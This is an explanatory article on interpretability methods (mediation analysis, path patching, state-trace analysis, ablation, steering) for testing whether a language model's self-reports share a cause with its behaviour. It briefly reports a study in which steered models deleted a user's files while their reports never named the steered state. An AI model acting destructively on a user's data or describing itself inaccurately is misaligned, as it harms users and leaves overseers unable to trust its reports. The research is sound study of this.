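# Separating verbal report from control of behaviour in AI systems by causal intervention

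## What it means to separate report from control

A large language model that reads a passage of Spanish can continue it in Spanish, and it can answer "Spanish" when a user asks what language the passage is in. Both outputs require the model to have identified the language somewhere in its computation. The same internal state might produce both outputs, or the model might represent the language in two separate states, one that guides the writing and another that supplies the answer.

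Researchers can test whether report and control are separate by changing a model's internal computation while it runs. If a change alters the model's answer but not the text it goes on to write, the two outputs do not depend on the changed part in the same way. In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, overwriting an internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer, but its continuation stayed in Spanish.

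The same problem arises whenever people learn about a model by asking it about itself. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice in which a developer gives a model a questionnaire and treats its answers as a prediction of how it will act. This takes far less work than a full behavioural test, but it is safe only if whatever produces the answers also produces the actions, or at least varies with whatever does.

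### How a transformer produces output

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. If *h*ₜ is the vector at position *t*, a typical layer makes two additions:

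*h*ₜ ← *h*ₜ + attention(*h*₁, …, *h*ₜ)

*h*ₜ ← *h*ₜ + MLP(*h*ₜ)

Attention moves information between positions. For position *t*, it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, with the weights summing to 1, and adds a weighted mix of their information. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. When a question about the language follows the Spanish passage, attention carries what earlier layers computed over the passage to the position where the answer will appear.

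After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one. The model therefore produces descriptions of itself through the same final steps as everything else it writes, and the output doesn't show which internal computations led to them.

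The vectors inside a network are called activations. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. Researchers usually find such a direction by subtracting the average activation under one condition from the average under a contrasting one. To get a direction for "all caps", Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison prompt. Researchers can then measure how far an activation *h* points along a direction *v*. They can also push the activation in that direction, which is called steering, by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.

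A measurement can show that the language of the passage is recoverable from the residual stream even if no later layer uses that information. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activation and observing the output.

### Report, control and what lies behind them

A report is an output in which a model describes its own state, disposition or reasons, in words or numbers. "I avoid risky bets" is a report, and so is a stated confidence of 80%. Control is the use of an internal state to select behaviour other than a report about that state, such as declining a risky bet. (This sense of control is unrelated to human control over AI.) The selected behaviour can also be verbal. When a model continues a passage in Spanish, its use of the state that represents the language is control, because the words it produces do not describe that state.

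Naming the language is a borderline case of a report. The answer "Spanish" puts the content of an internal state into words, but it describes the passage and doesn't present the state as the model's own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) similarly points out that a model doing sentiment analysis reads out its hidden states when it labels a review as negative, yet nobody takes this as evidence of introspection. The Spanish case therefore clearly illustrates two uses of one fact, but it is a poor example of self-description. Reports about risk-taking or confidence fit the definition better, but researchers have more trouble establishing what a true report would be.

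A readout is the later computation that turns an internal state into a particular kind of output, such as a questionnaire rating or a move in a card game. A shared generator is one internal state or set of components that causes both the report and the behaviour it describes. It has to be internal because an input, such as the Spanish passage, can also cause both the answer and the continuation, and that common cause reveals nothing about how the model is organised. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) look for a proximal cause, meaning one close to the outputs, that the report and the behaviour share. They count such a cause as evidence that the report arises from the process it describes.

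### Why reports and behaviour agree or disagree

Comparisons of models' reports with their behaviour have given mixed results. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for individual tasks and then, in separate sessions, chose one of two tasks and carried it out. When a model chose the same task on both repetitions, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a correlation of only .09 between models' self-ratings and human ratings of their behaviour, with a confidence interval that included zero. Noise in the human ratings does not explain this, since those ratings correlated at .51 with a second, independent set of ratings.

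Neither result identifies a mechanism. Agreement and disagreement can each arise in several ways, which the Spanish example makes easier to picture.

| Explanation | Route to the report | Route to the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One shared generator | passage → language state → "Spanish" | passage → same language state → Spanish text |
| One representation, separate readouts | passage → language state → answering readout → "Spanish" | passage → same language state → writing readout → Spanish text |
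| Separate representations | passage → state A → "Spanish" | passage → state B → Spanish text |
| Report by inference | prompt, earlier output or general knowledge → guess → "Spanish" | passage → language state → Spanish text |
| Difference in elicitation | wording of the question → one overall state → answer | wording of the task → another overall state → action |

The difference between a shared generator and separate readouts is a matter of degree, since any state needs some further computation before it becomes a word. If one generator drives both report and behaviour, changing it should change both together. With separate readouts, the readout for reports can distort or omit a fully active state, creating a mismatch between report and behaviour.

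*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives a possible example of report separated from control. It steered two open models from the Qwen2.5 family with a direction for "pain". Under steering, the 7-billion-parameter model chose to delete a user's files in nearly half of trials and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 38%, yet none of the larger model's reports after those choices named pain. The state was strong and readable at the point where the report formed, and a small trained add-on learned to report it without error. The experiments do not settle whether the model without the add-on has a route from the state to words that it does not use, or has no such route.

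A model's report can agree with its behaviour even when the two depend on separate representations. Suppose training on cautious choices makes a model choose cautiously and also, through other components, makes it describe itself as cautious. The report is then true, but changing the state behind the choices would not change the report. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, quote earlier researchers who acknowledged that, in their own results, report and state might be "two different effects of the same training data".

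A system can infer a state and report it without having access to that state. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had a model write a short text and then judge whether its temperature setting was high or low. This setting determines how randomly the software picks among likely tokens. The model sometimes judged correctly, and Comşa and Shanahan counted this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature had affected the text, which in turn had affected the judgement.

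Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, objected that a person who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer has not introspected it. They repeated the temperature test on four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the true setting. A model also judged its own temperature no better than a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence. The result shows that a plausible self-description can easily come from reading one's own output. It does not show that models lack access to their internal states, because temperature acts outside the network and the models tested date from mid-2025.

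According to the elicitation explanation, the gap between what a model reports and what it does comes from how it is tested. A questionnaire and a gambling task are different prompts, and they may put the model in such different states that a mismatch is weak evidence about how it represents risk. If both are in one conversation, a match is also hard to interpret. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models' stated intentions predicted their behaviour substantially when the statements were still visible during the task. Genuine dispositions could explain that, but so could priming, in which the report influences the behaviour.

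Kocielnik and colleagues argue that inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish between separate representations, separate readouts and an elicitation effect. They therefore add the same direction, at the same strength, while the model answers a questionnaire and while it performs a task. This holds the internal change constant, but the prompts still differ, so it does not remove every effect of elicitation.

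### Four criteria for an introspective report

According to Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, a report must meet four criteria to demonstrate what he calls introspective awareness. One is accuracy, which means that the description must be true. Another is grounding, which means that the description must causally depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" may be accurate but ungrounded, because it learned the phrase in training and did not inspect its own state.

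Internality requires the causal influence to run inside the model and not through text it has already produced. A report of steering fails this requirement if the model inferred it from odd sentences in its own output. The temperature judgements fail it too.

The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent internally that it is in the state. Lindsey gives the example of a model stimulated in a way that makes it more likely to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model need not have registered a thought about love before producing the word.

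Lindsey tests grounding with concept injection. He steers a model with the vector for a known concept, such as "love", and asks whether it notices anything. An urge to say "love" is not enough to answer this yes-or-no question, so a correct answer is indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, though Lindsey does not claim to have shown it directly. Singh and colleagues think a correct "yes" still proves little. A system that simply printed "my activations were altered" whenever some activation grew too large would answer correctly, by a direct causal path, without representing its own state in the sense Lindsey requires.

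Accuracy is the easiest of the four to measure, but it doesn't by itself show that a model has access to its internal states. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models saw example sentences with labels that the experimenters had derived from the model's own activations, and then predicted the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, did as well as the models or better, so a model could succeed without access to its internal states. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always guessing the most common label.

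Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found the same weakness by intervention. They trained small models to report the activation of a single neuron, and on ordinary text the reports tracked the true values closely. When they overwrote the activation of a late-layer neuron at positions before the end of the text, the reports tracked the new value no better than chance. The models had learned to predict the neuron's activation from other signals that usually vary with it, a failure that Morris and Plunkett named causal bypassing. Reports of some early-layer neurons did follow the new values, and training with overwritten activations repaired much of the failure elsewhere. Models can therefore learn to make grounded reports of this narrow kind, but ordinary training on correct answers does not guarantee that they will.

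Even a report that met all of Lindsey's criteria would not show whether the reported state controls behaviour. Grounding concerns only the causal link from the state to the report. Testing whether the state also guides behaviour requires a separate intervention.

### Human precedents and their limits

Psychologists encountered this problem in people long before language models existed. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and explain them using general beliefs about why people do things. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. In another study, outside observers guessed which words had influenced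 the subjects' answers, and their guesses were much closer to the subjects' own explanations than to the true influences.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount Smith and Miller's 1978 objection that Nisbett and Wilson compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, which cannot establish what any one person had access to. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon added that people may reliably report what they attended to during a task and still be wrong about why they reached their decision, a distinction that applies well to models.

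Blindsight is a case of behaviour without report. In 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described D.B., a patient whose visual cortex had been partly removed by surgeons. He said he saw nothing in much of one half of his visual field, yet when told to guess, he could point to lights there with considerable accuracy. The interpretation is disputed. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that such patients have faint, degraded vision and are cautious about calling it seeing. If so, the dissociation is partly due to their threshold for saying they see something.

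Models raise the same difficulty, since a missing report can reflect a high threshold for reporting as easily as a missing route from the state to the report. But the comparison does not show that a model acting on an unreported state has an unconscious mind, or that one reporting its state has an experience. A patient's "I see nothing" is evidence about their experience because people ordinarily have visual experience and can describe it. Language models learned to write about inner states from human text, and Lindsey notes that this lets them sound introspective whether or not they introspect.

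Transformers also differ from brains in mechanism. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares its findings with a theory in which the brain broadcasts selected information through recurrent loops, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers once for each token. The paper takes no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a commentary on the same work, likens the route behind the answer "Spanish" to access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for information that is available for reasoning, report and guiding action. This comparison concerns what the information can do and leaves open whether the model has subjective experience.

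## Causal paths to report and behaviour

When changing a prompt also changes a model's description of itself, the prompt may have acted through the internal state being described or by another route. Causal mediation analysis is a set of methods for measuring how much of an effect occurs through each route. Epidemiologists and computer scientists developed these methods to study drugs and social policy, and researchers have since applied them to neural networks.

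### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects the disease. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used this case to separate the drug's direct effect on the disease from its effect through the aspirin. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome.

Write X for the cause, M for the mediator and Y for the outcome. X starts at a reference value x* (no drug) and changes to x (drug). Y(x) is the outcome when an experimenter sets X to x, and M(x) is the value the mediator then takes. Y(x, m) is the outcome when the experimenter sets both X and M. E stands for an average over patients. The total effect compares the drug with no drug and lets everything else follow:

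TE = E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x*)]

For the natural direct effect, each patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it:

NDE = E[Y(x, M(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]

The natural indirect effect reverses this. Each patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it:

NIE = E[Y(x*, M(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

Pearl calls these effects "natural" because each patient's aspirin stays at a level that the patient would have chosen. A controlled direct effect instead fixes one dose for everybody. In a neural network, clamping a component at its value from the unmodified run gives a natural direct effect. Setting it to zero gives a controlled direct effect, though the network may never produce that value by itself.

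In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other systems they need not. Suppose a drug and aspirin cure a patient only when taken together, and the patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug cures this patient, so its total effect is 1. The natural direct effect is 0 because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the natural indirect effect is also 0 because aspirin does nothing without the drug. Under Pearl's general rule, the total effect equals the direct effect of going from x* to x minus the indirect effect of going back from x to x*. For this patient, going back means staying on the drug but losing the aspirin, which undoes the cure. That indirect effect is −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

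Language models are nonlinear, so a component can be necessary for a report and still show no indirect effect when a researcher copies its new value into an unmodified run. Clamping the component to its original value in the modified run would reveal its role. It is safer to do both experiments, because the first tests whether the component's change is sufficient to alter the report and the second tests whether it is necessary.

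Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) say that their paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, was the first to apply these definitions to deep language models. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it had taken for "man".

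They also measured the effects of attention heads, the units within each layer that carry out attention, on a different set of sentences. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The total effect was roughly the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the system is non-linear. The effects may not add up this way in other models or tasks.

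### Effects along chosen paths

Clamping a mediator blocks every effect that passes through it. Separating report from control requires a more selective intervention that stops a state from influencing one output while it still influences the other. Pearl's path-specific effect provides this. The analyst draws the system as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable that depends on it directly, and chooses which arrows stay active. Each variable then receives current values along the active arrows and reference-condition values along the inactive ones. The path-specific effect is the total effect of X in this altered system.

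In medicine, a path-specific effect can be well defined and still impossible to measure. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug. In the paper's simplified model, AZT can cause pneumonia, for which patients receive antibiotics, and headaches, for which they take painkillers. The drug, the pneumonia and both treatments affect survival directly.

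Suppose a doctor wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received the antibiotics they would have received without it. The doctor must then use the level of pneumonia reached with AZT for its direct effect on survival, and the level it would have reached without AZT for its effect through the antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because it takes different values on the two paths, much as a witness who recants gives different testimony. Formally, it is a variable that the treatment X reaches along active arrows and that has both an active and an inactive path to the outcome.

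Experiments can determine the path-specific effect if there is no recanting witness and the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent of one another. They can therefore answer the matching question about painkillers, since in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers. If there is a recanting witness, even a complete set of experiments is not enough, although Avin and colleagues mention linear systems as an exception.

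Their proof uses two imaginary populations. In both, two thirds of people have some condition without a treatment and one third have it with the treatment. In the first population, the treatment removes the condition from the two thirds who had it and causes it in the other third. In the second, a third of people have the condition either way, a third never have it, and a third lose it when treated. Every trial gives the same percentages in both populations, because nobody can be treated and untreated at once. The path-specific effect depends on how each person would have fared both with and without the treatment, which trials cannot measure.

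Researchers can run a language model on the same text with and without a change, and record every activation both times. As Vig and colleagues point out, this removes the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that normally only one of the two outcomes can be observed. Researchers can also isolate the effect along one path when there is a recanting witness, a variable M that lies on both that path and another. They save M(x*) from one run and feed it to a single later component in the other run, while everything else receives M(x).

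The researcher still has to choose what to treat as M, and a chosen neuron or direction may not correspond to anything as definite as taking an aspirin. The edited run also combines parts of two states that would not normally occur together, so the later layers may respond to the mismatch.

### One state and two outcomes

The formulas extend to two outcomes, a report R and a behaviour B, by applying them to each. Let X be a prompt that makes the stakes of a bet look low (0) or high (1), M an internal state that represents caution, R the model's rating of its own caution, and B its tendency to choose the safer bet. With invented numbers:

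M = X

R = 0.8M + 0.1X

B = 0.5M + 0.3X

Raising X from 0 to 1 raises R by 0.9 and B by 0.8. The terms in X alone represent effects of the prompt that do not pass through M.

| Intervention while X goes from 0 to 1 | Effect on report R | Effect on behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Hold M at 0 everywhere | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hold M at 0 only on its edge into R | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The middle row gives the natural direct effects, 0.1 for the report and 0.3 for the behaviour. Because this system is linear, subtracting these from the total effects gives the indirect effects, 0.8 and 0.5. M therefore accounts for most of the effect on the report and somewhat more than half of the effect on the behaviour. The last row gives a path-specific effect, in which the report loses access to the state but the behaviour keeps it. Researchers use path patching to make single-edge changes like this in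 transformers.

In the last row, M generates both the report and the behaviour by construction, even though the result looks like a clean separation of report from control. Similarly, if a heating system has a single temperature sensor, cutting the wire to the display blanks the display but leaves the boiler running, although both depend on that sensor. A late enough cut will separate almost any two outputs, because they must differ somewhere before they become different words. A single-edge cut therefore shows how much of the report depends on that edge and that the behaviour can occur without it, but not how far back the two routes join.

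Clamping M everywhere is more informative, since both effects shrink only if both outputs depend on M. But M is usually a vector with hundreds or thousands of components. If one part of it feeds the report and an unrelated part feeds the behaviour, clamping the whole vector reduces both effects, which looks like evidence of a shared generator.

### Points on and off one curve

A stronger test compares the effects of many interventions. Suppose a single quantity G determines both the report R and the behaviour B, so that R = f(G) and B = g(G), and nothing else affects them. A change of prompt, further training or a change to early-layer activations can then affect R and B only by changing G. Each value of G fixes one pair (R, B), so every intervention upstream of G must move the pair along the same curve.

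In one example, R = G and B = G². The first four conditions below change G in different ways, and the fifth gives a result that no value of G could produce.

| Condition | G | R | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild prompt | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Weak steering | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Strong prompt | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Strong steering | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Steering along another direction | none fits | 0.60 | 0.10 |

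Researchers do not know the true curve in advance, so they usually assume only that both outputs rise with G. Under this assumption, G alone cannot explain the last row, where the report is higher than under weak steering (0.60 against 0.40) but the behaviour is lower (0.10 against 0.16). Nor could it explain steering that pushed report and behaviour in opposite directions. A report of 0.60 with a behaviour of 0.30 would pass this test because it keeps the order of the points, even though the true curve pairs R = 0.60 with B = 0.36. Detecting that discrepancy would require more conditions with values close to these.

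Psychologists call this method state-trace analysis and credit it to Donald Bamber, who published it in 1979. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* applies it to people's ratings of sentences. It explains that the points all fall on a one-dimensional line if a single process produces them, but some will very probably fall off it if several processes do.

The method appeals to psychologists because ordinary dissociations are weak evidence. Finding a factor that affects one task but not another is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring two underlying variables, according to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, a study of how people judge others' thoughts and feelings. In the table, raising G from 0 to 0.2 raises the report by 0.20 but the behaviour by only 0.04. In a small, noisy experiment, researchers would not detect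 the change in behaviour and would claim a dissociation, even though a single quantity controls both outputs.

Researchers need more than one kind of intervention, because varying only one thing traces a single curve however the model is organised. In the caution example, changing the prompt alone gives R = 0.9X and B = 0.8X, a straight line, even though part of the influence bypasses M. At X = 0.7, R is 0.63 and B is 0.56. Setting M to 1 directly, with X at 0, gives a higher report (0.80) but lower behaviour (0.50) than at X = 0.7, which exposes the route that bypasses M. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of face recognition, similarly notes that several underlying variables can produce a single curve if they all vary together, and that repeating the analysis with a different experimental factor can sometimes reveal them.

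A broken curve also has more than one explanation. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* notes that it may mean there are two or more underlying variables, or that the assumption that the relationships rise steadily was wrong. In *Is State-Trace Analysis an Appropriate Tool*, Ashby (2014) objected that psychologists were using the method to count cognitive systems, which it was not designed to do. He also disputed the assumption that separate curves rule out any model in which only one parameter varies. In *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, Dunn, Kalish and Newell replied that he had misunderstood the method's logic, which they said needed only "nearly universal assumptions about psychological measurement". In a later exchange, *State-trace analysis — Misrepresented and misunderstood* defends the method more modestly, as an advance over older ways of reading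 such data but not as a final arbiter between theories.

Ashby's worry also applies to language models. Suppose one wording of a questionnaire gives R = G and another gives R = 0.5G, while B = G² for both. The results fall on two curves although G is the only internal quantity that varies, because the wording has changed the readout. The assumption that ratings rise steadily can also fail, since strong steering eventually makes a model's text incoherent, and a rating that had been rising may then fall. A shared generator might also have two independent parts, such as one for the strength of caution and one for its object. The points would then spread over an area even if report and behaviour shared the whole state. Points off the curve are therefore evidence against a single shared quantity upstream of all the interventions, but they do not show that report and behaviour have no components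 in common.

### Interventions that reach the report directly

Every test so far depends on researchers knowing where their intervention acts. Morris and Plunkett question this in their argument about causal bypassing. Researchers usually test grounding by changing the state and checking whether the report changes with it, but the intervention may change the state and the report separately.

Suppose an intervention I fully determines a state M, so that M = I. In one model, the report R depends on the state, with R = 0.9M. In another, it depends directly on the intervention, with R = 0.9I. Turning the intervention on raises the report by 0.9 in both models, and both reports are accurate, so an experiment that measures only the total effect cannot distinguish the models. The indirect effect, which passes through the state, is 0.9 in the first model and 0 in the second.

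Morris and Plunkett give an example for each common type of intervention. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can store "I am risk-seeking" as a fact about the model, separately from the disposition itself. A hint in a prompt can influence the model's answer and, separately, cause it to mention the hint. Injecting the vector for "bread" can simply make a model talk about bread, as in Lindsey's "love" example.

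They compare this to a person who has read about the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. That person may correctly guess that they are using the heuristic, even if they don't notice themselves using it.

They propose choosing an intervention that changes the state and could plausibly produce an accurate report only through that state. When they wrote, they knew of only one test that met this standard, the part of Lindsey's concept injection experiment that asks whether the model noticed an injection at all. Injecting the vector for an unrelated concept can easily make the model name that concept, but it should not directly make the model answer "yes". They later noted that even the yes-or-no question might not meet the standard. For example, a strong injection might make the model more inclined to say "yes" to anything,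 which researchers can check by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no".

Morris and Plunkett also say that an intervention would settle the matter if it were precise enough to alter one aspect of the internal state and nothing else except that aspect's consequences. They concede that without that precision, researchers fall back on intuitions about which bypasses are plausible.

When researchers can locate the state, they can use the mediation formulas for a more direct check, leaving the intervention in place and clamping M at its old value. In the first of the two models above, the report then returns to normal, and in the second it stays changed by 0.9. Tang and colleagues used the same principle when they overwrote neurons, changing the reported activation but leaving the usual clues to it in place. The check is harder for a disposition such as risk-seeking, because the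 state may be spread over many components. If the clamp misses some of them, a report that depends on the state will seem to bypass it.

### Reports that follow the examples in the prompt

A prompt can also determine a report without changing the state in question. Konrad's *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) tested this by keeping the named intervention the same and changing the examples before the question. The tests used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and steering directions for joy, anger, fear and calm.

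He first steered each model and recorded its answers to questions such as "How do you feel right now?" He then asked the same model, without steering, to predict its answer under one of the four directions (the target). In some conditions the prompt also contained four sample answers the model had produced under a different direction (the source). The main measure, source pull, was the prediction's word overlap with the real source answer minus its overlap with the real target answer. A positive value means the prediction resembled the wrong answer more than the right one. Each condition covered 240 combinations of question, target and source.

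| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Source answers, unlabelled | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Structured format: unlabelled | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
| Structured format: correctly labelled as source | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Structured format: falsely labelled as target | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

The last three rows use a different prompt format from the first two, so comparisons are fair only within each group. Unlabelled source answers shifted the predictions of all three models towards the source. Telling the models where the examples came from and instructing them to ignore the examples reduced the shift to about zero. False labels produced a clear shift in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen. With eight examples instead of four, the shift in Qwen and Gemma grew to about 0.11.

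Konrad argues that the mechanism behind a model's reports cannot be identified by observing them across many prompts under one fixed intervention. Even if the reports depend on the model's internal state, a mechanism that depends only on the prompt could produce exactly the same pattern. Researchers can distinguish the two only by changing the state while keeping the prompt the same. He therefore recommends that benchmarks of self-report also test whether reports stay the same when irrelevant evidence in the prompt changes.

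The argument is sound, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The model was not steered while it made the predictions, so it had no state of joy or anger to report, and only the name of an emotion in the prompt stayed fixed. The model had to forecast its own behaviour under a hypothetical change. Unlabelled examples of "my answer" are reasonable evidence for such a forecast, and the models largely stopped using them when told that they were irrelevant.

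The effects are also small. On this scale, the real target answers scored between −0.75 and −0.96, and Llama's shift of 0.126 was about 14% of the distance between the target and source ends. Even without examples, the pull was barely below zero, so the predictions were only slightly closer to the right answers than to the wrong ones. A fuller test would both steer the model while it reports and vary the examples, to see which the report follows.

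### The path through the model's own text

A language model's output becomes part of its input, so a report can itself cause the behaviour that follows. If a model writes "I avoid risky bets" and then has to place a bet in the same conversation, every later token can depend on that sentence. In the caution example, this adds a term to the behaviour:

B = 0.5M + 0.3X + 0.2R

The total effect on behaviour rises from 0.8 to 0.98. Cutting only the edge from M to R now lowers the effect on R to 0.1 and the effect on B to 0.82. The effect on B falls only because the model has read a different report, but a researcher who saw both effects fall might infer that report and behaviour share more internal mechanisms than they do. The reverse order causes a similar problem, since a model that bets before it reports can infer its self-description from the bet.

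The extra arrow also makes M a recanting witness. M affects behaviour both directly and through the report, and the cut removes only the path through the report. No experiment on a person could determine how changing the state would have affected their choice if their words had stayed the same. With a model, researchers can let the internal state change while supplying the words from the unmodified run. This blocks any effect carried by the words themselves, but later positions also attend to the activations computed at those words, which can still differ between the two runs.

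Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer or act, and a remark in it such as "I should be careful here" can shape both a later rating and a later choice. The rating and the choice would then agree because they follow from the same sentence, not because they share a generator inside the network. Morris and Plunkett note that their argument also applies to written reasoning, since a hint can affect the explanation and the answer by separate routes.

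Researchers usually elicit the report and the behaviour in separate contexts so that neither contains the other's text. They start two runs from the same prompt and apply the same intervention to both. In one run they ask for a self-description, and in the other they set the task. The model may still write out reasoning before it answers in either run. Researchers can prevent this by requiring an immediate answer or by measuring the probabilities of the first answer token before the model has written anything.

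A drawback of this protection is that the two runs end in different requests, so a mismatch between them may come from the difference in requests. An immediate answer is also a poor proxy for behaviour that depends on long reasoning, where an internal state guides what the model does in large part through text the model has already written.

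## Cutting one path and leaving the other intact

In the caution example, changing one term in one equation stopped the state from affecting the report but preserved its effect on behaviour. The causal paths in real networks aren't labelled. Researchers can do anything from deleting a whole component to altering a single connection, but most of these interventions remove more than the path from a state to a report.

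### Replacing a component's output

Ablation replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head or one neuron in an MLP, with a value that doesn't depend on the current prompt. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on some other prompt. Later layers still receive a value from the component, so the rest of the network keeps running.

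Ablating a component replaces its output for every later layer. If report and behaviour both use that output, both lose it, so the behaviour survives only when it can rely on other components. In an extreme case, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that zeroing a core set of parameters shared by several languages made the models worse at predicting text by several orders of magnitude. Zeroing parameters specific to one language did more selective damage.

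In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) ablated parts of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers, while it answered different questions about the same passage. One prompt asked for the passage's language, and another asked for the symbol that a table in the prompt paired with that language. A third asked whether the passage contained a question mark, which doesn't require identifying the language. Replacing the residual stream at layer 39 with its average over other prompts of the same kind cut accuracy in naming the language from 98% to 38%. Accuracy on the symbols fell by only 12 points, and accuracy on the question marks rose by 8.

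Choosing the symbol depends on the language but doesn't require naming it, so the ablation seems to have removed report while largely sparing control. But in the naming task, the language's name is also the next word the model will write, and the ablation may have erased that word along with the underlying state. Later layers may also have recovered the language from the passage better in one task than in the other.

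The replacement value also sets the strength of the intervention, often without the researcher noticing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four open models as they judged statements true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute asserted. If a neuron has the value *a* on a statement and *a*′ on its partner, let *m* be the midpoint between them and Δ = *a*′ − *a*. Replacing the neuron's value with *v* then has the strength

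λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

At λ = 1 nothing changes, at λ = 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it takes the value it has on the paired statement. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Zero ablation, which sets the neuron to 0, gives λ = 2(4 − 0)/(−2) = −4. An ablation meant to remove information has then pushed the neuron four times as far from the midpoint of 4 towards "false" as the false statement does.

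Mean ablation is neutral on average but not for each pair. For example, if the neuron's values are 4.1 and 3.9 and the dataset average is 4.5, λ is 5, so the ablated neuron signals "true" five times as strongly as before. In resample ablation, the strength depends on the other prompt. Strengths above 1 or below −1 put the neuron outside the range that the two statements produce, where later layers may respond in ways that no ordinary prompt would elicit.

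### Removing a direction

A component usually carries many signals, and a researcher may want to remove only one. If *v* is a vector of length 1 that represents caution, projecting it out replaces each activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Removing the part of a state *h* that lies along a direction *v* leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The removal affects every later component that reads *v*. To preserve other behaviour that uses the same state, the researcher must restrict the removal to certain positions, such as those where the model answers a question about itself.

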